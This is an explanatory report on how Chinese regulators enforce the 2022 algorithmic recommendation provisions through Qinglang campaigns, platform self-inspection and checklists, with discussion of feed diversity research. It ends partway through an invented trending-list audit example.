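# How China Enforces Its Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions: Qinglang Campaigns and Inspections

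## The rules and the powers behind them

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are China's main rules on the algorithms that online services use to choose what people see, assign work and set prices. Four government agencies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads the group. The other three are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees competition and consumer protection.

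Article 2 of the provisions covers anyone in mainland China who provides information to users with algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, filter search results, or dispatch and make decisions. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), lists feeds, short video, search ranking and shopping recommendations as typical cases. Article 2 also covers food delivery and ride-hailing services that use dispatch algorithms.

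The Provisions rank fairly low in Chinese law, which matters a good deal for the penalties. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of Chinese law, classes them as a departmental rule. Ministries issue such rules on their own authority, and the rules sit below laws passed by the legislature and administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet.

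On 17 September 2021, a few months before the Provisions, nine agencies issued the policy behind them, the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (DigiChina translation, 2021). The nine included the four above and the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. They gave themselves about three years to build a system of risk monitoring, security assessment, ethics review, algorithm registration and action against violations. Companies were to take primary responsibility for what their algorithms produce, and algorithms were to spread "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content in line with Party values. The plan therefore combines consumer protection with ideological control, as do the Provisions.

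### How the agencies share the work

Under Article 3, the CAC coordinates the governance of recommendation algorithms nationwide, while the telecommunications, police and market authorities supervise "on the basis of their respective duties and responsibilities". Local offices do the same in their own areas. An earlier draft named only the CAC, according to the notes to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

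Article 3 does not specify each agency's duties. A draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, the State Council regulation on which the Provisions partly rest, divides them more clearly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released the draft for public comment with its *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). Under Article 4 of the draft, the CAC would enforce the rules on online content, the telecommunications ministry would handle market access and network resources, and the police would deal with cybercrime and public order online. The draft groups the market regulator with the "other" departments.

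The labour ministry did not sign the Provisions, although one article covers platform workers' pay and rest. The ministry can still act as one of the "other relevant departments" in Article 3, but the CAC leads, even though it does not usually deal with labour issues.

### What platforms must do

Several duties concern content. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread positive energy. Article 11 applies this to the most visible places in an app: the front page, pop-up windows and trending lists (public rankings of the most popular current topics or searches). Platforms must set up manual intervention there and actively present content that fits mainstream values.

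Article 14, however, forbids platforms to manipulate trending lists or search rankings, hide information or over-recommend it to influence public opinion or escape supervision. The two articles are in tension because the same mechanism can fall under either one, depending on whose purpose it serves. A platform that pushes an approved story up its list by hand is complying with Article 11, but one that pushes up a story for a paying client is probably breaking Article 14.

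Article 8 requires providers to regularly review their algorithms, models, data and results, and bars them from building models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. It contains no test for addiction, such as a number of hours or a pattern of use.

Article 16 requires platforms to tell users clearly that they use a recommendation algorithm and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. They do not have to publish its code or the weight given to each signal. Under Article 17, platforms must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches recommendations off, the platform must stop providing them immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that a platform has attached to them. Article 22 requires a complaints channel with stated time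 limits for replies.

Four articles protect particular groups:

- Minors (Article 18): platforms may not push material that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, or use recommendations to get them addicted, and must make suitable content easy to reach, for instance through a special mode.
- Older people (Article 19): services must take account of their needs in travel, medical care and shopping, and must watch for fraud.
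- Workers (Article 20): platforms that dispatch work must protect pay and rest, and must "establish and perfect" their algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay, setting working time, and rewarding and penalising. The article, which followed reporting on delivery riders and protests by them, contains no maximum hours and no minimum delivery time.
- Consumers (Article 21): sellers may not use a customer's preferences or buying habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. Chinese users call the practice big-data price discrimination, and loyal customers often pay the most. The word "unreasonable" leaves room for a new-customer discount, say, and for a long argument about everything else.

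Algorithm filing, the registration of an algorithm with the CAC, applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which the Provisions do not define. Under Article 24, providers of these services must submit their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text they propose to publish within ten working days of launch. The CAC or its provincial office then has thirty working days to issue a number (Article 25), which the provider must display on its site or app (Article 26). Article 24 also requires providers to report changes within ten working days and to cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

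Under Article 25, complete papers are the only condition for receiving a filing number. Officials need not find the algorithm fair or safe, so the number is weak evidence that it is either. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, points to a dispute over the legal nature of filing, unclear limits on what companies must submit and the lack of a proper mechanism for disclosure. Liu would treat filing as a factual administrative act, roughly the recording of information, rather than a decision that grants or withholds a right. Xie and colleagues note that separate rules of January 2023 extended the filing duty to services that synthesise text, voices, images and virtual people, and to the firms that supply the technology.

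Under Article 28, the CAC and the other agencies may assess and inspect algorithms, propose corrections, and set a deadline for the platform to correct the problem (rectification). Platforms must keep network logs, cooperate, and supply the technical help and data that inspectors need. Article 29 requires inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, so outsiders depend largely on what the agencies and companies choose to publish.

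### What a breach costs

Article 31 contains the main penalty scale. If a law or an administrative regulation already provides for the breach, officials must apply that instead. Otherwise, they issue a warning or a public criticism and order the platform to correct the problem by a deadline. They order the platform to suspend updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to roughly 14,000 US dollars) only if it refuses or the circumstances are grave. Conduct that also breaks public-order or criminal law can lead to police penalties or prosecution.

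The 100,000 yuan fine is negligible for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Suspension is more serious because a feed that cannot add new material soon loses its audience and advertising, and an order to correct may mean rebuilding a profitable product. Any pressure the Provisions exert on a large platform comes mainly from these two measures and the regulator's wider power over its business.

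Under Article 33, providers that obtain a filing number by submitting false documents or hiding facts lose the filing and receive a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, officials also impose the suspension and a fine in the same range.

Many duties never reach the scale in Article 31. Under Article 32, officials must deal with breaches of these "according to the provisions of relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules". The division, in the official Chinese text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2022), runs as follows. (DigiChina's translation has a slip here and lists Article 16 twice.)

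| Duty | Article | Where the penalty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream values and positive energy | 6, 11 | Other laws and rules |
| No models that cause addiction or overspending | 8 | The Provisions' own scale |
| More varied content, clearer ranking rules | 12 | No penalty |
| No manipulation of trending lists | 14 | The Provisions' own scale |
| Disclosure of how algorithms work | 16 | The Provisions' own scale |
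| Option to switch recommendations off | 17 | The Provisions' own scale |
| Protection of minors and older people | 18, 19 | Other laws and rules |
| Fair treatment of workers | 20 | Other laws and rules |
| Fair prices for consumers | 21 | Other laws and rules |
| Complaint channels | 22 | The Provisions' own scale |
| Algorithm filing and display of the number | 24, 26 | The Provisions' own scale |
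| Security assessment | 27 | Other laws and rules |
| Cooperation with inspections | 28, second paragraph | Other laws and rules |

Article 12 is the part of the Provisions that comes closest to addressing the "information cocoon," a feed so narrowed to a user's tastes that other topics and views rarely appear. The Provisions never use that phrase. Article 12 only encourages platforms to remove duplicate content and break up runs of similar items, and neither penalty article covers it. An official who wants a platform to widen its feeds therefore has to persuade the platform or rely on another article.

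Officials must rely on content law to enforce the values duty. Fang, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, describes the Cybersecurity Law as the main legal basis for content rules, and notes that amendments in force since 1 January 2026 increased platforms' liability for failing to monitor content or to cooperate with regulators. This helps officials act against a platform that carries banned material, but it is harder to see what a platform has violated if its feed is lawful and contains little uplifting content.

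The labour duty has the weakest legal support. Article 20 mostly refers back to rights that workers must already hold under other law, and gig workers (the riders, drivers and couriers who get their work through platforms) often lack an ordinary employment contract. A proposed amendment to the E-Commerce Law, which NPC Observer posted as *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）* (2026), would create a general statutory duty for e-commerce platforms to protect the lawful rights of the workers and merchants involved, but it sets no figures for pay or hours.

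Pricing is better covered. The Personal Information Protection Law, which Article 1 cites as one of the bases of the Provisions, separately bans unreasonable price differences produced by automated decisions, and its maximum fines are far above 100,000 yuan. The duties listed in Article 32 are therefore not minor. A breach may bring a larger penalty under another law, or none, depending on whether such a law exists and whether the agency in charge of it chooses to act.

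The revision of the Internet Information Services Measures could change this balance. The text would grow from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), and would include duties on recommendation algorithms that are now spread across separate rules. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) lists among the revision's provisions a ban on using algorithms to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision, protection for workers tied to platform services, and new sanctions such as a bar on registering new users. Because Article 31 gives way to administrative regulations, any penalties in the revised Measures would replace the small fine wherever the two overlap. Public comment closed on 2 August 2026, and in December the head of the CAC still listed the revision as a future task.

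### The Qinglang campaigns

The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns. A Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaign is a fixed-length national drive against one named problem. The CAC orders these campaigns under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Zhuang Rongwen heads the CAC under both names and is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

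Orders pass down the Party hierarchy. Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) is a translation of a typical order, for a two-month campaign against malicious stories about companies. The central office addresses it to the cyberspace offices of the provincial Party committees and of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body that administers parts of Xinjiang. The order cites the year's plan for the series and starts the campaign at once. GMT8 Press' *Starting today, we will carry out a special three-month campaign* (2026) records that a campaign on account names went to the same offices under the same plan. Other agencies can join a campaign. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes one that the CAC coordinated with the Ministry of Public Security.

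A case against a single company works differently from a campaign. Jin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, reports one against a Beijing developer whose app, while running in the background, had collected records of the other apps that users installed and deleted. Officials established the facts, found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, ordered the company to correct them, and gave it a warning and a fine. A campaign begins when the central authorities name a problem, with no accused company or finding of fact. Provincial offices and platforms then look for the problem. Some of what they find may turn into cases, but a platform can also change its product without any official deciding that it broke a rule. This suits the duties in Article 32 fairly well, because officials can use a campaign to press for better treatment of riders before anyone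 has settled which law would punish worse treatment.

Zhuang (2026) reports in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, that the series included more than 60 campaigns from 2021 to 2025, which removed 828 million items of illegal or harmful information and acted against 170 million accounts. That is about one new campaign a month. The figures are the regulator's own, and Zhuang does not break them down by campaign or explain how they were counted.

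Most of this activity concerned content. Zhuang singles out the stirring up of antagonism, disorder among fan groups, online abuse, harm to minors and malicious stories about companies, and discusses algorithms in a separate passage on technology. Zhongguo Wangxin's *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a review in the CAC's magazine, lists account names, misuse of AI, fake personas in short videos and group livestreams as the year's campaign subjects, and also treats work on algorithms separately. Two campaigns, in 2022 and in 2024–25, targeted algorithms themselves. The official totals count removed items and closed accounts, so they hardly reflect results such as a platform rewriting its dispatch rules or widening the range of content in its feed.

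## How self-inspection and official checks work

The CAC opened its first algorithm campaign on 8 April 2022, less than six weeks after the Provisions took effect, and scheduled it to run until early December. The order, available in English as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), contains five tasks:

1. Companies go through every use they make of algorithms, compare it with the Provisions, assess their own "algorithm security capabilities" and correct what they find (self-inspection).
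2. A joint team led by the CAC, with other departments and local cyberspace offices, inspects some companies on site. Local offices may inspect others in their area.
3. Officials explain algorithm filing to companies and press them to complete it.
4. Companies appoint a body and dedicated staff for algorithm security, in proportion to the size of their business, and write internal rules for them.
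5. Companies correct the problems that inspectors find by a set date.

"Security" has a wide meaning here. It includes harm to users and to public order as well as hacking.

The CAC told inspectors to concentrate on large sites, platforms and products with a strong capacity to shape public opinion or mobilise people. Roughly the same test determines who must file an algorithm, so the companies most likely to be inspected were also those with filings to check. The order specifies neither the number of inspections nor the method for choosing companies. It bars officials from leaking information, favouring relatives and friends or making covert deals, which are risks when a local office inspects a big local employer.

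If inspectors found a company's measures incomplete, badly carried out or ineffective, they gave it feedback and a deadline to fix them. If the company had broken the law, they were to order a correction and punish it under the Provisions. The CAC set no standard deadline and did not require anyone to publish the findings.

In the 2022 campaign, companies had to assess themselves directly against the Provisions, which was a practical weakness because many of the duties there are too general to measure. A company checking whether its feed "leads users into addiction" has no definition of addiction to apply, so it will probably conclude that the feed does not.

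### The 2024–25 campaign

The second algorithm campaign was much shorter and more tightly organised. The four agencies that wrote the Provisions issued the notice jointly. Cai Ming's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide from the law firm Guantao, dates the notice to 12 November 2024. It became public on 24 November, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*.

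The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* sets out three stages. Companies had until 31 December to inspect and correct themselves. Officials were to verify the companies' reports in January 2025 and finish an in-depth assessment of whether the corrections had worked by 14 February. A company that first heard of the campaign on 24 November therefore had a little over five weeks to examine its algorithms, and officials had about as long to check the reports.

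On 19 January, Cai notes, the CAC also began a month-long campaign to clean up the internet for the Spring Festival, which called for more patrols of recommendation functions. Some local offices were presumably handling the official checks and this campaign at the same time.

The agencies named five problems:

- feeds that push near-identical content, which creates information cocoons and encourages addiction;
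- manipulation of trending lists;
- the pursuit of profit at the expense of gig workers, for instance through delivery times so short that riders break traffic rules and have accidents;
- big-data price discrimination;
- a lack of algorithms that do users good, especially minors and older people.

Of the problems on the campaign's list, the Provisions' own penalties cover only trending lists and addictive feeds, which gave the agencies a good reason to have companies correct themselves. The list also includes problems that the earlier rules had not solved. The 2021 plan allowed three years to build a system of algorithm governance. That period ended in September 2024, and two months later the agencies started a campaign against problems that The Standard describes as persistent.

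The CAC also opened a dedicated email address where the public could report the five problems. It accepted reports until the campaign's last day, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). Officials were to verify the tips, have platforms correct confirmed problems promptly and tell users the result. In principle, this gave the regulator evidence beyond what the platforms chose to provide. But users could report only the problems they noticed. A rider knows when a delivery time is impossible, but a shopper who sees only one price has no way of knowing that someone else paid less.

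### How the 2024 checklist works

The main new element was a document attached to the notice, the *算法专项治理清单指引*, or guide to the list for algorithm governance (the 2024 checklist). It breaks each problem into points to verify, some of which anyone can check by opening the app. For example, one point in Cai's guide is that a platform may not force users to choose interest tags. An official can create an account and see whether the tag screen has a skip button.

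The part on platforms' responsibility for algorithm security works differently, because most of what it covers happens inside the company. The duty behind it is Article 7 of the Provisions, which requires platforms to have management systems and technical measures for, among other things, reviewing how their algorithms work, assessing security and protecting data. In Cai's account, the checklist turns this into three points:

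| Subject | What the platform must do | What it can show an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Review of how algorithms work | Set up rules and technical measures for the review, and sum up how they operate and what they have achieved | The rules, the summary and records of reviews |
| Model assessment | Assess the security of its models regularly and sum up the results | Assessment reports |
| Data security | Set up rules and technical measures to protect data, and sum up how they operate and what they have achieved | The rules, the summary and records of their use |

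Under each point, companies must also cooperate with official inspections. Cai therefore advises them to keep logs and reports of their monitoring, self-assessments, updates and emergency responses, so they can provide these records when officials ask.

This is more precise than Article 7. An inspector can ask for the last assessment report, and a company that has none fails the point. But "regularly" could mean every month or every two years, and the three points don't specify what an assessment should measure or what result would count as a failure. A careful study of a model and a hastily completed form could therefore both pass.

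Much of the paperwork also existed already. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, lists the four documents in an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. Cai finds that the statement usually covers the checklist's points on security responsibility one by one. On Cai's reading, the checklist adds an emphasis on practice, since a company now has to show that it follows the rules it described when it filed. How much difference this made depended on how thoroughly officials checked in January.

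### What the authorities published

Results of the 2022 algorithm campaign are hard to find. Niu Yibing, a deputy head of the CAC, gave combined totals for all 13 Qinglang campaigns of that year, which covered far more than algorithms, at a press conference reported in *2023年“清朗”专项行动重点整治九大方面问题* (2023). Officials had removed more than 54.3 million items of illegal or harmful information, acted against 6.8 million accounts, taken down some 2,890 apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and closed over 7,300 websites.

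A second set of figures covers the CAC's law enforcement as a whole. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023) reports that authorities investigated 8,608 websites and platforms in 2022. They warned 6,767 of them (almost 79%), suspended the operation or updates of 621 and fined 512 (about 6%), a pattern that fits the penalty scale in the Provisions. These totals cannot be credited to the algorithm campaign, because they would also include sites that carried pornography or gambling. They also do not show which companies the joint teams visited, what the teams found or whether authorities fined anyone because of a recommendation algorithm.

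The most visible product of that year is the public register of algorithms. In August 2022, halfway through the campaign, the CAC released its first batch of 30 filings, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The campaign may have helped, since pressing companies to file was one of its five tasks, but the Provisions had already required filing since March. Outsiders learned little from the filings, because the public part was usually a single page with six short answers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank.

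The second campaign is somewhat better documented. In January 2025, MLex's *Chinese local authorities, major platforms respond to algorithm governance campaign* described local authorities and large platforms as active participants. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action* dates the CAC's statement on recommendation algorithms to 22 May, more than three months after the campaign closed.

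By contrast, the campaign against AI misuse that the CAC began in April 2026 produced figures at every stage. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the first phase authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They also removed over 6 million items of content, acted against 26,000 accounts, and took down about 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gave figures of 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, and 2,400 websites and apps. These probably cover only the second phase, since the count of items is lower than in the first report. The CAC also named large platforms that had strengthened their controls and published examples of penalised accounts and apps.

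Part of the difference comes from the subject matter. The first phase dealt with violations such as unregistered models and AI content without the required label. These can be counted individually, and an official can find many of them from outside the company. An unfair dispatch rule is one fault inside one company, even if it governs the work of a million riders.

That explains why there are no large numbers, but not why there are no numbers at all. The CAC could have published how many companies it inspected in 2022, which points on the 2024 checklist companies failed most often, and how many missed their deadlines. All of these are easy to count and would expose no trade secrets. The numbers for AI misuse are limited too, because they come from the regulator and measure how much officials removed, which is a poor guide to how much misuse remains.

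### What an inspector can learn from a platform's own records

If a platform reports that it assesses its ranking model every quarter, an inspector can learn from the documents who carried out the last assessment, what they tested and what the company changed afterwards. The inspector can also look for gaps in the records. If the rules require a review before each major update, and the company has made ten such updates but has only four reviews on file, it has either skipped reviews or failed to keep records of them.

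Cai reports that the checklist requires platforms to keep logs for trending lists, recording the time, each item's rank and the data behind its popularity score. An inspector can use these logs to recalculate a past list and look for items that ranked higher than their scores justify. But the platform creates and stores the logs, so an inspector who receives only a selection cannot easily tell what is missing.

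Answering other questions requires access to the running system. To find out whether an app charges two customers different prices for the same hotel room, someone has to send matching requests from both accounts at the same moment. Checking whether a feed narrows means using an account for days or weeks and counting the topics that appear. Old records are a poor substitute because they show what the system did for its actual users, while the inspector wants to know what it would have done if one fact about a user had been different. Large platforms also change their models often and may run several at once, so an inspector has to confirm that the model in the report is the one now serving users.

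Article 28 of the Provisions already gives officials the power to do all this. It is not public whether the inspectors of 2022 or the officials who checked results in January 2025 used it this way. Local offices showed some technical ambition in the 2026 campaign. Beijing combined platforms' self-inspection with routine patrols, technical screening and checks on leads. Zhejiang's corrective work included frequent regression tests, in which developers repeat the same tests after each change to see whether an old fault has returned. A recommendation system could be tested in a similar way with a fixed set of test accounts.

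Any such test needs agreement on what to measure, and China has been slow to reach it. Writing about generative AI in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia Kai, a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, credits a February 2024 technical document as the first from a national body to give the security assessment of AI algorithms real content, by defining its object, scope and standards. The document is not binding, and Jia expects its effect to depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors understand and use it. For recommendation algorithms, the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published a management standard, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*, on 24 November 2025. This was exactly a year after the second campaign was announced, so the companies that inspected themselves in 2024 did so without the standard.

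### Why rely on self-inspection at all

The obvious objection to self-inspection is that companies investigate themselves. They earn money from feeds that hold users' attention, and their own employees would have to call those feeds addictive.

One good argument for relying on self-inspection is that officials could hardly examine every ranking system in China even once. Shen Wei reports in *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益* (2026) that an effort focused on the algorithms that govern gig workers dealt with eight major platform companies in 2025 and was extended to 25, plus some local platforms, in 2026. Those numbers are small for a country with 1.1 billion internet users, and the effort covers only one of the five problems in the 2024 notice.

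Self-inspection also draws on the company's knowledge of its own systems. A platform's engineers know where a rule sits in the code and what else will change if they alter it, whereas an inspector could spend most of a visit finding that out. Because the systems change so often, even a perfect inspection may be out of date within months. A company's own review process, if it works, continues after the officials leave. Chinese regulators have built this approach into their rules. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, a scholarly chapter, describes the "primary responsibility" of platforms as a basic principle of platform governance that many regulations contain.

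Self-inspection works only if companies believe that someone will catch a false or careless report. The 2024–25 timetable allowed only one month of verification to create that belief. In a December 2026 article, Zhuang, the head of the CAC, calls platforms the first checkpoint of online governance, but complains that some still care more about traffic than responsibility and that they need to be more able and willing to police themselves. The complaint is about online content in general, but self-inspection depends on the same ability and willingness.

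Knowing how often officials' checks in January 2025 found problems that platforms had left out of their own reports would help show whether the checks and self-inspections worked. A rate near zero could mean that companies reported honestly or that officials checked superficially, and telling which would require tests on the running systems. A high rate would show that the official checks were effective but the self-inspections were not. The CAC has the records needed to calculate this rate.

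## Recommendation feeds and trending lists

A feed can narrow even if nobody designs it to. The system shows a user some videos, records which ones the user finishes, likes or skips, and then shows more videos like the ones the user finished or liked. It gets feedback only on videos it has shown, so a topic that drops out of the feed has few chances to return.

In a hypothetical example, a feed starts with ten topics in equal shares, and a user finishes 60% of the cooking videos and 40% of the others. Each new batch gives every topic the share it had among the finished videos in the previous batch. Although the user's taste stays the same, cooking rises from 10% of the feed to 14% after one batch, passes half after six and reaches about 86% after ten.

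Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* describes research that found this kind of loop in more than 500 million records from a video service and Microsoft News. Matching by similarity and learning from positive feedback pushed users towards an information cocoon. Negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and random exploration counteracted this.

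Real recommenders are less simple than the cooking example. Han Shangyou, president of the short-video app Douyin, told an event hosted by the CAC in March 2025 that users soon tire of a feed with only one kind of content. *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025) reports that Douyin therefore uses a model with more than 100 objectives. Douyin was describing itself at an event it helped to organise, but its commercial reasoning is plausible. Boredom probably limits how narrow a feed becomes, though perhaps not very strictly.

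### What the checklist asks of feeds

Several points in the 2024 checklist address this loop. The requirements below come from Cai's guide, and the last column lists suggested ways for an official to test them.

| Subject | What the platform must do | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Interest tags | Let users skip the tag screen, see the tags behind their feed and manage them | Open a new account and try |
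| Off switch | Make it convenient, stop recommendations at once, keep the app usable and not pester users to switch back on | Switch off and use the app for a week |
| "Not interested" button | Show similar content less often | Press it on one topic and count before and after |
| Repetition | Remove duplicates, mix topics and sum up the results | Count topics over several days |
| Addiction | Build a prevention mechanism and sum up the results | Read the platform's records and test the mechanism |
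| Personal data | Tell users what kinds of data feed the recommendations and get their consent | Read the consent screen |

The Provisions already required an off switch that works immediately. The checklist bars apps from undermining it by barely working without recommendations or by wearing users down with pop-ups. It also has officials verify that apps remove duplicates, which Article 12 only encourages.

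The requirement to show content less often after a user presses "not interested" does not specify how much less, so a platform could comply by cutting cooking videos from ten a day to nine. The checklist also does not define addiction any better than the Provisions do. Cai, a lawyer, reads it as requiring safeguards that people can see, assess and adjust, and advises platforms to explain theirs with flow charts or pseudocode. That would give inspectors something to test, but the advice is not binding.

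The 2025 standard from the Internet Society of China, whose drafters included Alibaba and the short-video company Kuaishou, recommends that users be able to set how strongly the feed favours each type of content, with the feed moving gradually to the new setting. It also recommends that platforms keep the feed varied unless a user has explicitly asked for only certain types, but it sets no minimum level of variety.

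### What the platforms changed

On 22 May 2025 the CAC described the results so far (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*). It said Douyin had added a feature that shows users what they have recently viewed and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle and shopping app also known as RedNote, had launched a similar tool with an "Explore More" button, meant to take users beyond their usual topics in one click. The CAC said more vaguely that WeChat, Kuaishou, the microblogging site Weibo and the video site Bilibili had improved user choice, variety and transparency.

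A CAC official also admitted that feeds still fell short of public expectations, because some features did not work well and much of the recommended content was of low quality. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) gives the same two complaints. The official promised regular inspections. The CAC does not say in either report which platforms fell short or how it had judged them.

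Platforms also explained their systems more openly. Kuaishou published the rules for its trending list. Douyin opened a website about its algorithms in March 2025 and later added an interactive demonstration. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* describes how visitors can drag a slider that adds random variation and watch a list of recommendations become more mixed. The demonstration uses an imaginary user, so it does not show how much variation Douyin adds to real feeds.

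In November 2026 Zhongguo Wangxin, the CAC's magazine, said that platforms' "cocoon assessment" and "one-click cocoon-breaking" functions had made recommendations more transparent and varied, but it gave no measurements. Anyone with the apps can confirm that the buttons exist, but finding out whether they change what people see is much harder.

Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie (2026), researchers at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, argue in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* that the effect is small. They accept that the campaign did some good, but find that platforms generally put the new tools deep in their settings menus and almost never promote them in the feed, so very few people use them. For those who do, the algorithm soon returns to their old interests unless they respond positively to the new material straight away.

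Their second complaint fits the way the loop works, because a reset changes the current mix of topics but not the learning rule. If the cooking fan resets the feed to ten equal topics and then watches as before, cooking again makes up more than half the feed after six batches. Wang and Zhang give no usage figures and do not describe a test, so their criticism is closer to informed observation than to measurement. They want regulators to require prominent placement of the tools and regular prompts, and they want outside bodies to test the tools and publish a ranking.

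An experiment may eventually show how readily people turn off personalised recommendations. AEA RCT Registry (2025), a register of randomised trials in economics, lists a trial of 1,200 Douyin users in three groups of 400, planned for May to July 2025. The researchers expected to be able to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of users who turn them off. The registration predates the trial and contains no results.

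### Whether feeds have become more varied

Nobody appears to have published independent measurements of feed diversity from before and after the 2024–25 campaign. Without them, nobody outside the platforms can say whether the campaign made feeds more diverse. Data from before the campaign is now available only if a researcher or platform happened to keep it.

The result would also depend on the measure. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes two common measures. ("Filter bubble" is the usual term in English-language research for something close to an information cocoon.) Category coverage is the number of categories a user sees divided by the number available. Entropy also reflects how evenly the feed is spread across categories. It is calculated as −Σ *f* log *f* divided by a normalising value, where *f* is each category's share of the feed.

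A feed can score high on coverage and low on entropy. After ten batches in the cooking example, all ten topics still appear, so coverage is 100%, but entropy has fallen to about 30% of its maximum. The Internet Society of China's standard suggests "content coverage" as an indicator without giving a formula, so a platform could report excellent coverage for a feed that is almost entirely cooking.

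A fall in diversity does not prove that the algorithm caused it, because users may have found what they like. In one comparison in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, users' positive behaviour affected diversity more than the choice between two recommendation systems did.

*PersonaAct* (2026), the closest thing to an outside audit of the Chinese platforms, used software agents to imitate users with different habits. On new Bilibili accounts, the variety of recommended videos fell as the agents kept watching. The study also scored how easily a user could get out of an established pattern, with higher scores meaning it was easier. For one persona, the score was 0.27 on Bilibili, 0.24 on Kuaishou and 0.11 on Douyin. The differences depended on the persona as well as the platform, so these scores don't rank the platforms overall. The results suggest that feeds could still narrow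 after the campaign, but the study has no earlier baseline for comparison.

In *信息平台的内容封闭性传导效应及机制研究*, a study of the news app Toutiao, Xu and Long (2024) note that scholars still disagree about whether content on platforms narrows at all, and why. Some of the disagreement may come from how long researchers observe users. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users could be in narrow "micro-bubbles" during one session and still see a much broader set of topics over the long run. A one-evening test could therefore show a cocoon that would not appear over several months.

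*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) followed users for seven days and measured narrowing by comparing how many categories each person had seen with the median user's count. This measure stayed stable for active users and rose for those who watched fewer than three videos a day. This pattern is surprising if heavy use causes information cocoons, but the measure could explain it, since people who watch very little will tend to fall behind the median whatever the algorithm does.

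Some evidence supports the regulator's interest in transparency. Qu and Xu (2026), in *解构“信息茧房”*, found that users who saw an algorithm as transparent reported weaker information cocoons, partly because they searched more actively for information. But the study measured users' perceptions of the algorithm, and people who search widely might also be more likely to feel they understand it.

### What a trending-list log can reveal

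A trending list is easier to audit than a feed because all users see roughly the same list. Platforms must keep logs, publish the principles, basis and main factors of the ranking with examples, and monitor for abnormal accounts that could manipulate the list.

Suppose a platform's published rule is that a topic's score equals its searches in the past ten minutes plus five times its new posts. An inspector receives this invented log:

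| Time | Topic | Rank | Searches | Posts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | School meals | 2 | 90,000 | 4,000 | 110,000 |
| 20:00 | Film premiere | 9 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 20:00 | New phone | 38 | 6,000 | 300 | 7,500 |
| 20:10 | Film premiere | 2 | 42,000 | 2,100 | 52,500 |
| 20:10 | School meals | 3 | 92,000 | 4,200 | 113,000 |
| 20:10 | New phone | 4 | 95,000 | 310 | 96,550 |

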